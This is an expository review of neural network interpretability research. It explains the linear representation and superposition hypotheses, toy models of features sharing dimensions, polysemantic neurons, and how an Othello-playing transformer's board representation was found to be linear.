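# How Hypotheses About Neural Network Internals Are Tested and Replaced, with Superposition and Linear Features as the Main Cases

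## What the superposition and linear representation hypotheses claim

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. A training procedure tunes these weights until the function performs some task well, such as predicting the next word of a text. The people who build a network design the training procedure, but they do not choose what the network learns, and reading the finished weights as a list of numbers reveals little about it. Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability does this by studying the numbers inside the network as it runs.

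That work rests on hypotheses about how networks store information, two of which have become standard. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network stores a property of its input, such as the language of a text, as a direction in a space of numbers. The superposition hypothesis is that a network stores more such properties than the space has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic and Harvard, gave both ideas their current form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers justify a method by assuming the hypothesis, without testing whether it is true.

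### Activations, features and directions

A network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer outputs for an input x is its *activation vector*, h(x). A layer with m neurons has *width* m, and its activation vector has m entries, so each input becomes a point in an m-dimensional *activation space*. For a layer of width 2, this space is a plane. Language models have layers hundreds or thousands of neurons wide.

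A *feature* is a property of the input that someone claims the network represents, such as that a text is in French or that a picture contains a dog. Its value can be 1 or 0 for present or absent, or a matter of degree. Elhage and colleagues loosely defined features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular. They had considered counting any function of the input, but that would include "cat plus car", which does not seem to be a feature in the way "cat" and "car" do. They had also considered counting only properties that people can understand, but that would exclude a chemical pattern that no chemist has named, which a network that predicts protein structure might rely on. The definition matters because, as they also noted, whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features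 to be.

A *direction* is an arrow in activation space that specifies how much to add to each neuron's activation. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to single words. The step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so adding one gender vector to the embedding of a male word gives a point near the embedding of its female counterpart. The pattern is inconsistent. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in one such test and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

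To find out whether a layer carries a feature, researchers usually train a *probe*, a small model that predicts a named property from the activations. For French, they would collect activation vectors for many texts, label each text by language, and fit a weighted sum of the m entries that separates the two groups. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers catalogued many properties that probes could extract, from syntactic categories to sentence length. However, a layer can carry information that no later layer uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and urges care in interpreting the presence of information in a network.

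An *intervention* tests whether a network uses a feature. Researchers change an activation or a weight and check whether the network's behaviour changes as their hypothesis predicts. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that detect French text and silenced them one at a time. Silencing one raised the prediction loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion, so a neuron can detect French and have little effect on the model's predictions.

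### The linear representation hypothesis

Suppose a layer represents n features. Write fᵢ(x) for the value of feature i on input x, and wᵢ for the direction that belongs to it. The hypothesis is then that

h(x) ≈ f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + … + fₙ(x)wₙ

On a French text about a dog, with every other feature at zero, the activation vector is roughly the French vector plus the dog vector. The French vector is the same whether or not the text is about a dog. The features themselves can be very complicated functions of the input. For example, recognising French is not a linear function of the letters on the page. Only the step from feature values to activations has to be a weighted sum.

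The main reason to expect linear features is that most of the arithmetic in a neural network is linear. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the current activations, so it can pick out a feature in a single step if that feature lies along a direction. Reading a feature in a non-linear format would generally take more layers. Elhage and colleagues offer the inefficiency of non-linear formats as an intuition, and they construct an example of one that works, so linear features are likely but not necessary.

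How many features have to fit the formula? Lee and colleagues credit Smith (2024) with separating two answers:

- The **strong form** is the claim that *all* features a network uses are directions.
- The **weak form** is the claim that *some* are.

A single sound counterexample refutes the strong form, and researchers have since proposed several, such as days of the week represented on a circle. Almost no evidence counts against the weak form, because if one feature turns out not to be a direction, others may still be. Successful tests do not generalise well either, because studies that use the same word may examine different features. One study of "gender" turned "king" into "queen", while another looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses. New models also keep replacing the ones that researchers tested. Lee and colleagues doubt that such a loose claim should be called a hypothesis,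 and they propose that it specify a model, layer, feature and dataset.

Even for a single feature, the claim that it "is a direction" can mean different things. Park and colleagues (2024) studied concepts that come in opposed pairs, such as male and female words, and separated three claims about them: the difference vectors of all the pairs lie in a shared subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a fixed vector to the activations can change it. They proved that a suitable way of measuring angles unifies the three claims, but the proof covers only the last layer of a language model. At any earlier layer, a successful probe does not guarantee that adding the vector will change the concept.

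### Superposition

A space of m dimensions has room for exactly m mutually perpendicular directions, and perpendicular directions do not disturb one another. To read off feature i, take the inner product of h with wᵢ (multiply matching entries and add up the results), and the contribution of every perpendicular feature vanishes. Once more than m features have directions, some pair must overlap. With directions of length 1, the reading for feature i becomes

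wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ

The sum on the right is *interference*, the error that other active features cause through their overlap with feature i. If the French and dog directions have an inner product of 0.2, an English text about a dog gives a reading of 0.2 for French.

An error of 0.2 may be tolerable, but twenty such errors at once would not be, so superposition depends on *sparsity*, meaning that each feature is active on few inputs, or that few features are active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues argue that many natural features are sparse, since most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King, for example. High-dimensional spaces also have more room than intuition suggests, because the number of directions that are *nearly* perpendicular to one another can grow exponentially with m.

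For a definition, Shi and colleagues adopt the one in Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, which has two conditions. A set of features is in *superposition* if it meets both:

- **Overlap.** The direction of every feature in the set has a non-zero inner product with the direction of at least one other.
- **Recoverability.** A single *decoder*, meaning a function from the activation vector back to the feature values, recovers every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance ε.

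R² measures how well a decoder recovers a feature. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the decoder's mean squared error to the feature's variance. A perfect decoder scores 1, and a decoder that always guesses the feature's average scores 0. Recoverability requires an R² of at least 1 − ε for each feature.

Without the recoverability condition, a network that added up a million features in one dimension would count as storing them. Elhage and colleagues used a looser test that lacks this condition. They made the feature directions the columns of a matrix W and said that superposition occurs whenever WᵀW is not invertible. WᵀW is never invertible when n exceeds m, so a network meets this test even if it has discarded the surplus features by giving them directions of length zero.

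The two-condition definition also has a gap, since it doesn't require n to exceed m. Two features whose directions are 80 degrees apart in a three-dimensional space meet both conditions, because the directions overlap and a decoder can separate them perfectly. Shi and colleagues add a ratio, the number of recoverable features divided by m. A value above 1 means that a layer holds more recoverable features than it has dimensions, which is the idea that first made superposition interesting.

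Interference can also be helpful. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of words that occur together in Wikipedia text, and found that related words share directions. An active "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", and because the two words tend to occur together, this error often moves the reading closer to the correct value.

Two common observations fall short of showing superposition. One is a linear feature. Take a layer of width 2 with French along one axis and dog along the other. The linear representation hypothesis holds perfectly there, and nothing overlaps. A probe or an intervention that confirms a direction therefore leaves superposition open. (The dependence does run the other way: superposition, as defined here, presupposes the weak form for whichever features it concerns.)

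The other observation is a *polysemantic neuron*, one that responds to several unrelated properties of the input. Rotating the same layer by 45 degrees puts French along (0.71, 0.71) and dog along (−0.71, 0.71), so both neurons now respond to both features. The inner product of the two directions is still −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so the features do not interfere and both remain exactly readable. Unlike overlap between directions, polysemanticity depends on where the neuron axes lie. Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as an explanation of polysemantic neurons and trained small networks in which it does produce them, but one cannot infer superposition from a polysemantic neuron.

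### Two features in one dimension

The smallest possible case of superposition is simple enough to work out by hand. Elhage and colleagues considered a layer of width 1 that stores two features in opposite directions, and Shi and colleagues calculate how well different decoders can read it. Let f₁ and f₂ each be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of each other, and let the layer store

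h = f₁ − f₂

One decoder uses a ReLU, the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. It estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). The rival is the best linear decoder, which works out to p + h/2 as its estimate of f₁. With p = 0.05 there are four cases:

| Active features | Probability | h | ReLU estimate of f₁ | Best linear estimate of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
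| Neither | 0.9025 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Only f₁ | 0.0475 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Only f₂ | 0.0475 | −1 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Both | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The ReLU decoder makes a mistake only when both features are active. They cancel, h is 0, and the decoder reports that neither is there. This happens with probability p², so the mean squared error for f₁ is p². The variance of f₁ is p(1 − p). Hence

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

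which is about 0.947 at p = 0.05 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

The linear decoder scores 0.5 for every value of p. Half of the variance of h comes from f₁ and half from f₂, and making both features rarer shrinks the two halves equally. The decoder's outputs for −1 and +1 can differ only in sign, so it cannot ignore f₂.

Whether the two features are in superposition depends on the decoders allowed, the tolerance, and the input distribution. With a tolerance of 0.1, they are in superposition if a ReLU decoder is allowed, but not if only linear decoders are. The same layer therefore holds two readable features per dimension in the first case and none in the second. At a tolerance of 0.05, even the ReLU decoder just misses. Its R² also drops to 0.57 at p = 0.3 and to zero at p = 0.5. If the two features always occurred together, h would be 0 on every input and no decoder could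 recover either feature.

Storing both features still gives less error when they are rare. Storing f₁ alone and always reporting f₂ as absent gives a total squared error of p, or 0.05, while storing both gives 2p², or 0.005.

A linear probe can score poorly on a feature that is almost perfectly readable. A researcher who fits one to this layer and gets an R² of 0.5 might wrongly conclude that the network stores the feature poorly. Changing the score can also change the decoder without the researcher noticing. If the researcher takes the same linear estimate and declares f₁ present whenever it exceeds 0.5, the answer is right on 99.75% of inputs, compared with 95% for always answering "absent". The cut-off is a non-linear step, so this rule is a stronger decoder than the linear probe alone.

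The gap between decoders widens in larger layers. Shi and colleagues review results for the case where at most k of n features are active at once. A single linear map that recovers every such combination needs a width that grows nearly as fast as k². A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation vector can work with a width on the order of k log(n/k), given suitable directions.

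Researchers should not always use the strongest decoder available, because an elaborate search procedure may recover values that no later layer could extract. The decoder in the example does not have this problem, since a single ReLU neuron in the next layer could compute ReLU(h). But a decoder that is too weak misses features that the network can use. A claim that a layer holds n features is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the decoder.

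### Six levels of claim

Recovering a feature's value is only one of several things researchers claim to have done. Shi and colleagues sort these claims into six levels. The examples below, which use a French-text feature, are illustrations, not experimental results.

| Level | What researchers must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L1, represented | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess that ignores the activations | A probe guesses the language of a text more accurately than someone who knows only how common French is |
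| L2, accessible | A decoder of a stated class recovers the feature with R² of at least 1 − ε | A linear probe recovers the share of French words in a text with an R² of 0.95 |
| L3, identified | A method recovers the direction itself from activations, up to order, sign and scale | Given unlabelled activations, a method returns the arrow along which the network stores French |
| L4, substitutable | Replacing the activations with a reconstruction preserves the network's later behaviour | Researchers swap h for a weighted sum of recovered directions, and the network predicts the same next words |
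| L5, causally used | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Researchers add the French direction during an English prompt, later layers that favour French words respond, and the network continues in French |
| L6, mechanistically faithful | The account predicts the effects of changes that played no part in building it | Researchers correctly predict which later neurons fall silent, and which words follow, when they remove French halfway through a bilingual dialogue |

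In the one-dimensional example, the linear decoder's 0.5 is enough for L1. With a tolerance of 0.1, the ReLU decoder reaches L2.

The levels need not be reached in order, and Shi and colleagues warn against treating them as a chain of implications. It is easy to construct a case of accessibility without identification. Suppose two independent features have values that follow bell curves of equal spread, and a network stores them along perpendicular directions in a plane. Anyone who knows the two directions can read both values exactly. But the cloud of activations has the same shape from every angle, so no one can find the directions from the activations alone.

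Substitution can also succeed without a faithful account of how the model works. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of a language model with interpretable pieces and added correction terms for whatever the pieces failed to capture. On a given prompt, the replacement reproduces the original model's output exactly because the correction terms carry all the computation that the pieces leave unexplained.

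Evidence that a model causally uses a direction can be strong but narrow. In an Anthropic research update of November 2025, which Shi and colleagues place at L5, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added a harmful intent to the questions. Pushing the activations against a single "refusal" direction raised it to 93%. The update included no broad check for side effects, and the result is not evidence about whether the layer holds more features than dimensions. The result also doesn't prove that the researchers found exactly the right direction, because any vector that overlaps with the right one will move the activations partly along it.

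Superposition, as Prieto and colleagues define it, requires overlap plus recovery at L2. It can hold even when nobody can find the network's directions, or when the network never uses the features. The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is more demanding because it concerns the features a network *uses*. A curved pattern that a probe finds in the activations refutes it only once an intervention shows, at L5, that the network's behaviour depends on that pattern.

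## Why one neuron responds to several unrelated things

In early attempts to interpret neural networks, researchers looked for concepts in single neurons, with some success. Barez and colleagues describe two groups that inspected text-processing networks neuron by neuron in 2015 and 2016 and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation or line length. Nobody had trained the networks to track these things. Image networks also contain neurons that detect curves. If every neuron tracked a single concept in this way, researchers could list a network's features by going through its neurons.

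Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the earliest report of such neurons in machine learning to Nguyen and colleagues in 2016. In 2017, Olah and colleagues showed a neuron in an image network that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies, and suggested that neurons may be the wrong units for understanding a network. In large language models, neurons that respond to only one kind of thing seem to be rare.

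The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation. If a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to respond to several of them. Shi and colleagues note a precedent in word embeddings, where Arora and colleagues showed in 2018 that the embedding of a word with several meanings is roughly a weighted sum of one vector per meaning. But Elhage and colleagues knew of no unambiguous demonstration that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, and they set out to provide one.

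### A toy model with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so nobody can simply check whether they outnumber its dimensions. Elhage and colleagues got around this by inventing the features. Each input to their toy model is a list of n numbers, f₁ to fₙ, which stand for the values of n features. Each number is 0 with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a small p makes the features sparse. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

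h = Wf

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction wᵢ, so the first line is the weighted sum from the linear representation hypothesis. The second line reads each feature back along its own direction, adds an adjustable constant bᵢ (a *bias*), and applies the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the loss, which is the average over inputs of

Σᵢ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²

The *importance* Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature i adds to the loss. In a classifier that distinguishes dog breeds, for example, a feature for floppy ears would have high importance.

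In the simplest demonstration, five features of unequal importance competed for two dimensions, and the outcome depended on p:

- At p = 1, the two most important features got perpendicular directions and the network dropped the other three.
- At p = 0.2, the four most important features formed two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. The network dropped the fifth.
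- At p = 0.1, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

A network with 20 features and five dimensions behaved similarly. The less important features began to share dimensions first, and the most important ones did so only when p was very low. A control network without the ReLU represented only the five most important features, no matter how sparse the features were.

The loss explains why the ReLU matters. For the control network, it is roughly proportional to

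Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wⱼ · wᵢ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second is the cost of interference, and in a linear network it always cancels the gain from squeezing in an extra feature. With a ReLU, the interference term changes. Very sparse inputs rarely contain more than one active feature, so consider an input on which only feature i is active, with a value of 1. The squared error that it causes in feature j is now

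ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ)²

With a bias of zero, this value is zero whenever the inner product is negative, so two features can point in opposite directions without interfering as long as they are never active together. A slightly negative bias also removes interference from small positive overlaps, but it lowers the correct readings of feature j.

### When sharing beats dropping a feature

Elhage and colleagues isolated the trade-off in the one-dimensional case worked out earlier, now with features that vary in size and importance. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance I, with I at most 1, and leave the biases at zero. If the network drops the second feature, it loses I times the average of f₂², which is Ip/3. If it stores the two in opposite directions, it errs, as before, only when both are active, with probability p². Both readings are then wrong by the smaller of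 the two values, whose square averages 1/6. The two losses are

dropping: Ip/3

sharing: (1 + I)p²/6

Sharing is better when p < 2I/(1 + I). If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, sharing is therefore better only when p is below about 0.18. Each arrangement's loss changes smoothly with p, but the better arrangement switches where the two losses are equal. Elhage and colleagues call this switch a *phase change*, by analogy with water freezing. They trained ten networks for each combination of importance and sparsity, discarded the worst, and found regions that broadly matched their calculations.

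In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without biases exactly and found another arrangement, in which both features point the same way and the network outputs their average for each. When the features are equally important, this works better than pointing them in opposite directions once p exceeds 4/7. McGrath also found that some of the transitions are gradual. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the main plots and reported that the boundaries look quite different with other activation functions. The sharing is easy to reproduce, but when it begins depends on the details of the toy model.

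Scherlis and colleagues (2022), whose work Shi and colleagues review, derived a condition for features to share dimensions in a different toy model. The model has a quadratic loss and independent features with mean 0 and variance 1. Sharing depends on kurtosis, E[f⁴]/E[f²]², which measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. If kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve, features of middling importance can share dimensions, while the most important get their own and the least important get none. If it is below 3, no features share dimensions. Sparsity matters in this model because it raises kurtosis. For example, a feature that is usually 0, and with probability p takes one of two opposite values at random, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so sharing requires p below a third.

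### The shapes that features form

To study the geometry, Elhage and colleagues gave 400 equally important features 30 dimensions. They measured the share of a dimension that each feature gets as

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The sum includes feature i itself, so a feature perpendicular to all others scores 1. In an opposite pair, each feature scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. As the researchers varied the sparsity, the scores clustered at a few fractions, each of which belongs to a regular shape:

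| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Many of these shapes are solutions to the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling electrons arrange themselves on a sphere. Larger arrangements tended to break up into small shapes in perpendicular subspaces, which limits how many features can interfere at once. For example, five features in three dimensions formed a triangle and an opposite pair. During training, the loss dropped suddenly when features jumped from one fraction to another.

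Correlations between features changed how their directions were arranged. Training tended to place features that occur together in perpendicular directions, or side by side if there was no room for that. When there was no room even for that, training merged two such features into their sum. Features that never occur together ended up in opposite directions.

The shapes also depend on the toy model. In some cases where Elhage and colleagues' network forms many small shapes, Scherlis and colleagues' quadratic model favours one large block of overlapping features.

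### From shared dimensions to mixed neurons

The first toy model does not explain mixed neurons because it has no meaningful neurons. Rotating all its feature directions together leaves every output unchanged, so the axes are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the middle layer. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so training can favor features that line up with individual neurons. At each sparsity level, they trained 1,000 copies of a network with ten features and five neurons and examined the best one.

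When p was at least 0.5, each neuron responded to one feature. Between about 0.2 and 0.5, three neurons still responded to one feature each, while the other two shared three features. Single-feature and mixed neurons can therefore coexist in one layer, as they do in real networks. At p between 0.05 and 0.08, all five neurons were mixed and together represented eight features. Below about 0.04, each of the ten features corresponded to a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

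The researchers acknowledged that this second model has a weakness, because its task doesn't need the middle ReLU. If the neurons have biases, training makes the biases positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where a ReLU does nothing. A third model had to compute absolute values, which does require the ReLU, and it also developed mixed neurons as its features became sparser.

Elhage and colleagues expected real networks to show superposition and to contain both neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to several. They thought the toy models' link to adversarial examples might carry over too. They were much less sure about the geometric shapes and the jumps during training, and wrote that the geometry seems in some ways "too elegant to be true".

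"Toy Models of Superposition" also compares its toy models with earlier observations of real networks. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, later layers have more mixed neurons, which fits the toy models if complex visual features are rarer than edges. In language models, the first layers seem extremely mixed, and the paper suggests that they distinguish many rare uses of the same string, such as "die" in English, German and Dutch. Sparsity can explain both patterns, but only after the fact, because nobody had measured how sparse the features in either kind of network are. The paper lists that measurement as an open question.

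### Mixed neurons without crowding

Superposition is not the only way to get a mixed neuron. A layer can have room for every feature and still mix them.

One possible explanation is the rotation described earlier, in which perpendicular features lie at an angle to the neuron axes. This is more plausible in some parts of a network than in others. Current language models are *transformers*, in which each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. No activation function acts on the individual entries of this sum. Rotating it and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would not change what the network computes, so training has little tendency to line features up with the axes, and we should expect mixed entries even without superposition. Inside a transformer's MLP layers, each neuron has its own activation function, so rotating the features would usually change what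 the layer computes. Rotation is a weaker explanation there, but it is still possible if the neurons mostly operate in a range where they are almost linear, as in the second toy model.

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) proposes another possibility, *incidental polysemanticity*. A network's weights are random before training, so each feature happens to activate some neurons slightly more than others, and training strengthens these accidental differences. Regularisation, an extra penalty in the loss that can favour sparse activity, pushes each feature to concentrate on few neurons, and noise in the neurons can have a similar effect. If two features happen to activate the same neuron most strongly at the start, both may become concentrated on it and remain so even though other neurons are free. This does little harm if the features rarely occur together and the next layer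 can tell them apart, for example because they push the neuron's activation in opposite directions.

A rough calculation shows how common such accidents might be. Suppose each of n features is assigned at random to one of m neurons. The expected number of pairs that share a neuron is n(n − 1)/(2m). With 100 features and 100 neurons, that is about 50 pairs, even though each feature could have had its own neuron. With 1,000 neurons, it is still about five. Real training doesn't assign features at random, and if two features often occurred together, the resulting errors would push them onto different neurons.

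Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism in simplified settings and, according to Shi and colleagues, also observed it in trained models. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* describes it as a second cause that can operate alongside crowding. The mechanism also complicates the definition of superposition. Two features on one neuron have overlapping directions, so if a decoder can recover both, they meet both conditions for superposition even though the layer had space to keep them apart.

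### Evidence from trained language models

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) looked for superposition in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It used *sparse probing*, which trains a probe to predict a feature from at most k neurons in an MLP layer. Setting k = 1 finds the single neuron that best predicts the feature, and raising k shows whether a few neurons together predict it better. The paper tested over 100 features, including programming languages, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people.

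In the early layers, single neurons responded to many unrelated phrases, but sums of a few neurons picked out particular compound words such as "social security". For example, if one neuron outputs 1 for "social security" and "apple pie", and another outputs 1 for "social security" and "prime number", their sum is 2 for "social security" and 1 for the other two phrases, so a threshold between 1 and 2 isolates "social security". The early layers also had large weights and negative biases, which filter out interference in the toy models. Gurnee and colleagues inferred from these statistics that the first quarter of the MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the rest.

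This is good evidence that early layers spread features over mixed neurons, and it fits superposition well, because there are many more possible phrases than neurons. But it doesn't rule out the alternatives, since a feature rotated away from the axes would also need several neurons. The argument from weights and biases also assumes that real networks filter interference as toy models do. The study didn't find more recoverable features than dimensions in any layer, because it tested only about a hundred features and even the smallest model has many more neurons than that per layer.

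In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed dedicated to a single feature, such as whether a text is Python code. They cautioned that no available method could settle whether a neuron has only one meaning. This is partly because the result depends on the choice of examples. A probe trained to distinguish politicians' names from other people's names may find a neuron that responds to anything political. If a neuron fires on every example of a feature but also on much else, it may respond to several unrelated features, or it may represent one broader feature that the researchers did not think of.

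As models grew, some features gained their own neuron, others split into finer features, and many showed no clear change. These mixed results bear on Elhage and colleagues' working definition of a feature as something to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The French-text neurons mentioned earlier are a further complication, since silencing one had far less effect in the largest model than in the smallest, perhaps because other neurons did the same job.

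Measurements of mixing can overstate it. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) took the 30% of neurons in GPT-2, an older language model, that responded most strongly to each class of text in a dataset. On IMDB, a set of positive and negative film reviews, the two groups of neurons overlapped by more than 60%. The paper treats this as a high degree of polysemanticity. But two random groups of that size would overlap by 30% on average, and positive and negative reviews share most of their vocabulary, so many of the shared neurons may just respond to film reviews.

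A neuron can also seem to respond to unrelated concepts because the words for them are spelled the same. A neuron that fires for "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may only be detecting the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies this as a confound in metrics of superposition and proposes a score for how much of a neuron's apparent polysemanticity comes from shared spelling. According to the paper, earlier work on polysemantic neurons had not checked for this.

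There is also reason to doubt neurons that seem to respond to only one thing. Researchers often label a neuron by looking at the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021, as summarised by Shi and colleagues) applied this method to random directions in activation space and found coherent patterns about as often as for neurons. A convincing theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that neuron to represent the theme.

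### Telling the explanations apart

The angles between feature directions would show whether rotation is enough to explain why a layer's neurons are mixed. It is enough if the features are perpendicular, but not if they overlap. Measuring the angles requires knowing the directions. Researchers can read the directions from the weights of a toy model, but in a language model they must estimate them, usually with learned dictionaries of directions whose reliability is disputed.

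Crowding and accident both produce overlap, so overlap alone would not distinguish them. The clearest evidence of crowding would be finding more than m recoverable features. Researchers could also train wider versions of the same network. Under crowding, features no longer need to share neurons once m reaches n, whereas in the lottery calculation above, doubling the width only halves the number of accidental pairs. This test gives a clear result only if n stays fixed, and a wider language model may well learn more features.

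A third test would be to retrain the network from different random starting weights. Accidental pairings should change from run to run, while some pairings caused by crowding should recur, because correlations between features strongly influenced which ones ended up together in the crowded toy models. The test would reveal little about features with no particular correlations, since crowding would not favor any particular pairing of them.

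These explanations can all be true of the same network, and even of the same neuron. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. They note that in a 2024 review, Bereska and Gavves considered rotation, redundancy caused by noise in training, and crowding, and adopted crowding as a working hypothesis. "Working hypothesis" seems fair, because the toy models show that crowding can produce mixed neurons and the language-model results are consistent with that explanation.

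### Changing the architecture to reduce sharing

Researchers can also try to build a network with less mixing, rather than explain the mixing in an existing one. In their toy models, Elhage and colleagues removed superposition by penalising the total activity of the middle layer. The loss rose because the network no longer represented its less important features. Lecomte and colleagues found that regularisation can *cause* mixed neurons when a layer has more than enough neurons for its features. These results are compatible. A penalty on activity can outweigh the benefit of representing marginal features when the layer is crowded, but when there are spare neurons it can concentrate two features on one neuron that both happened to align with at the start of training. Such a penalty therefore does not reliably get rid of mixed neurons.

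Shi and colleagues review experiments in which Kong and colleagues (2026) gave networks more neurons without more connections. They split each neuron into several sub-neurons and divided its incoming weights among them, so the number of non-zero weights stayed the same. On tasks built from logical formulas, splitting lowered measures of polysemanticity and improved accuracy, most of all when each neuron represented many features. Accuracy also improved in image networks and in deeper networks.

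The accuracy gain is evidence against a pure rotation, which would lose no information and leave no collisions for splitting to relieve. Kong and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer collisions between features. However, extra neurons should reduce both forced and accidental collisions, so the experiment can't distinguish crowding from incidental polysemanticity. Splitting neurons at random also worked nearly as well as splitting them deliberately, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from having more, sparser neurons, regardless of which features each one represents.

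Elhage and colleagues also predicted that *mixture-of-experts* models would need less superposition. These models run only some blocks of neurons on each input, so they can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

Weight-sparse transformers are language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. Barez and colleagues class this training among methods that aim to make a network interpretable by design. It tests whether a language model can do its job with neurons that are easier to interpret, and how much performance it loses. A good result would not show why neurons in ordinary, densely connected models respond to several unrelated things, because a network trained under different constraints may store the same information differently.

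## How a non-linear finding about an Othello model became a linear one

A small transformer trained on Othello seemed to be a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reported that the model represented the positions of the pieces in a format that linear probes could not read. A year later, other researchers found a linear format in the same model by describing the pieces differently.

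### A model that receives only moves

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can therefore flip discs far from the new one, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

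Li and colleagues trained a transformer with eight layers of width 512 on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of squares in order of play, and its only task was to predict the next move. Nobody gave it the rules, the layout of the board or the colours of the discs. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that the model had not memorised games, they trained another copy without any game that opens on C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. That copy had an error rate of 0.02%.

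Whether a move is legal depends on the current colours of the discs around it, but the input lists only the moves. The researchers wanted to know whether the model computes the state of the board internally or relies on statistical regularities in the lists of moves.

### Linear probes fail and non-linear probes succeed

The researchers trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20% at every layer, only modestly better than the 27–29% they reached on an untrained network. Non-linear probes with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons had an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with at least 25% on the untrained network.

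The essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* points out that a sufficiently powerful non-linear probe could decode the list of moves from the activations and then compute the board itself. The probe's poor score on the untrained network is some evidence that it wasn't doing this, since that network's activations also carry information about the moves.

Interventions gave stronger evidence. Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the non-linear probe's output showed a different state for it. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edits. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, with an average of 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. The model's moves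 therefore depended on the activations that the probe used as input. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

### Whose disc, not which colour

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes examining individual neurons in the same model. On odd-numbered moves, one neuron responded when D1 was white and E2 was black. On even-numbered moves, it responded when D1 was black and E2 was white. Black plays the odd-numbered moves, so in both cases the neuron responded when D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held a disc belonging to the player about to move.

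*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) applied this description to the whole board, labelling each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" otherwise. Linear probes for black, white and empty had reached between 62% and 75% accuracy, depending on the layer. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6%, compared with 98.7% for the best non-linear probe for colour.

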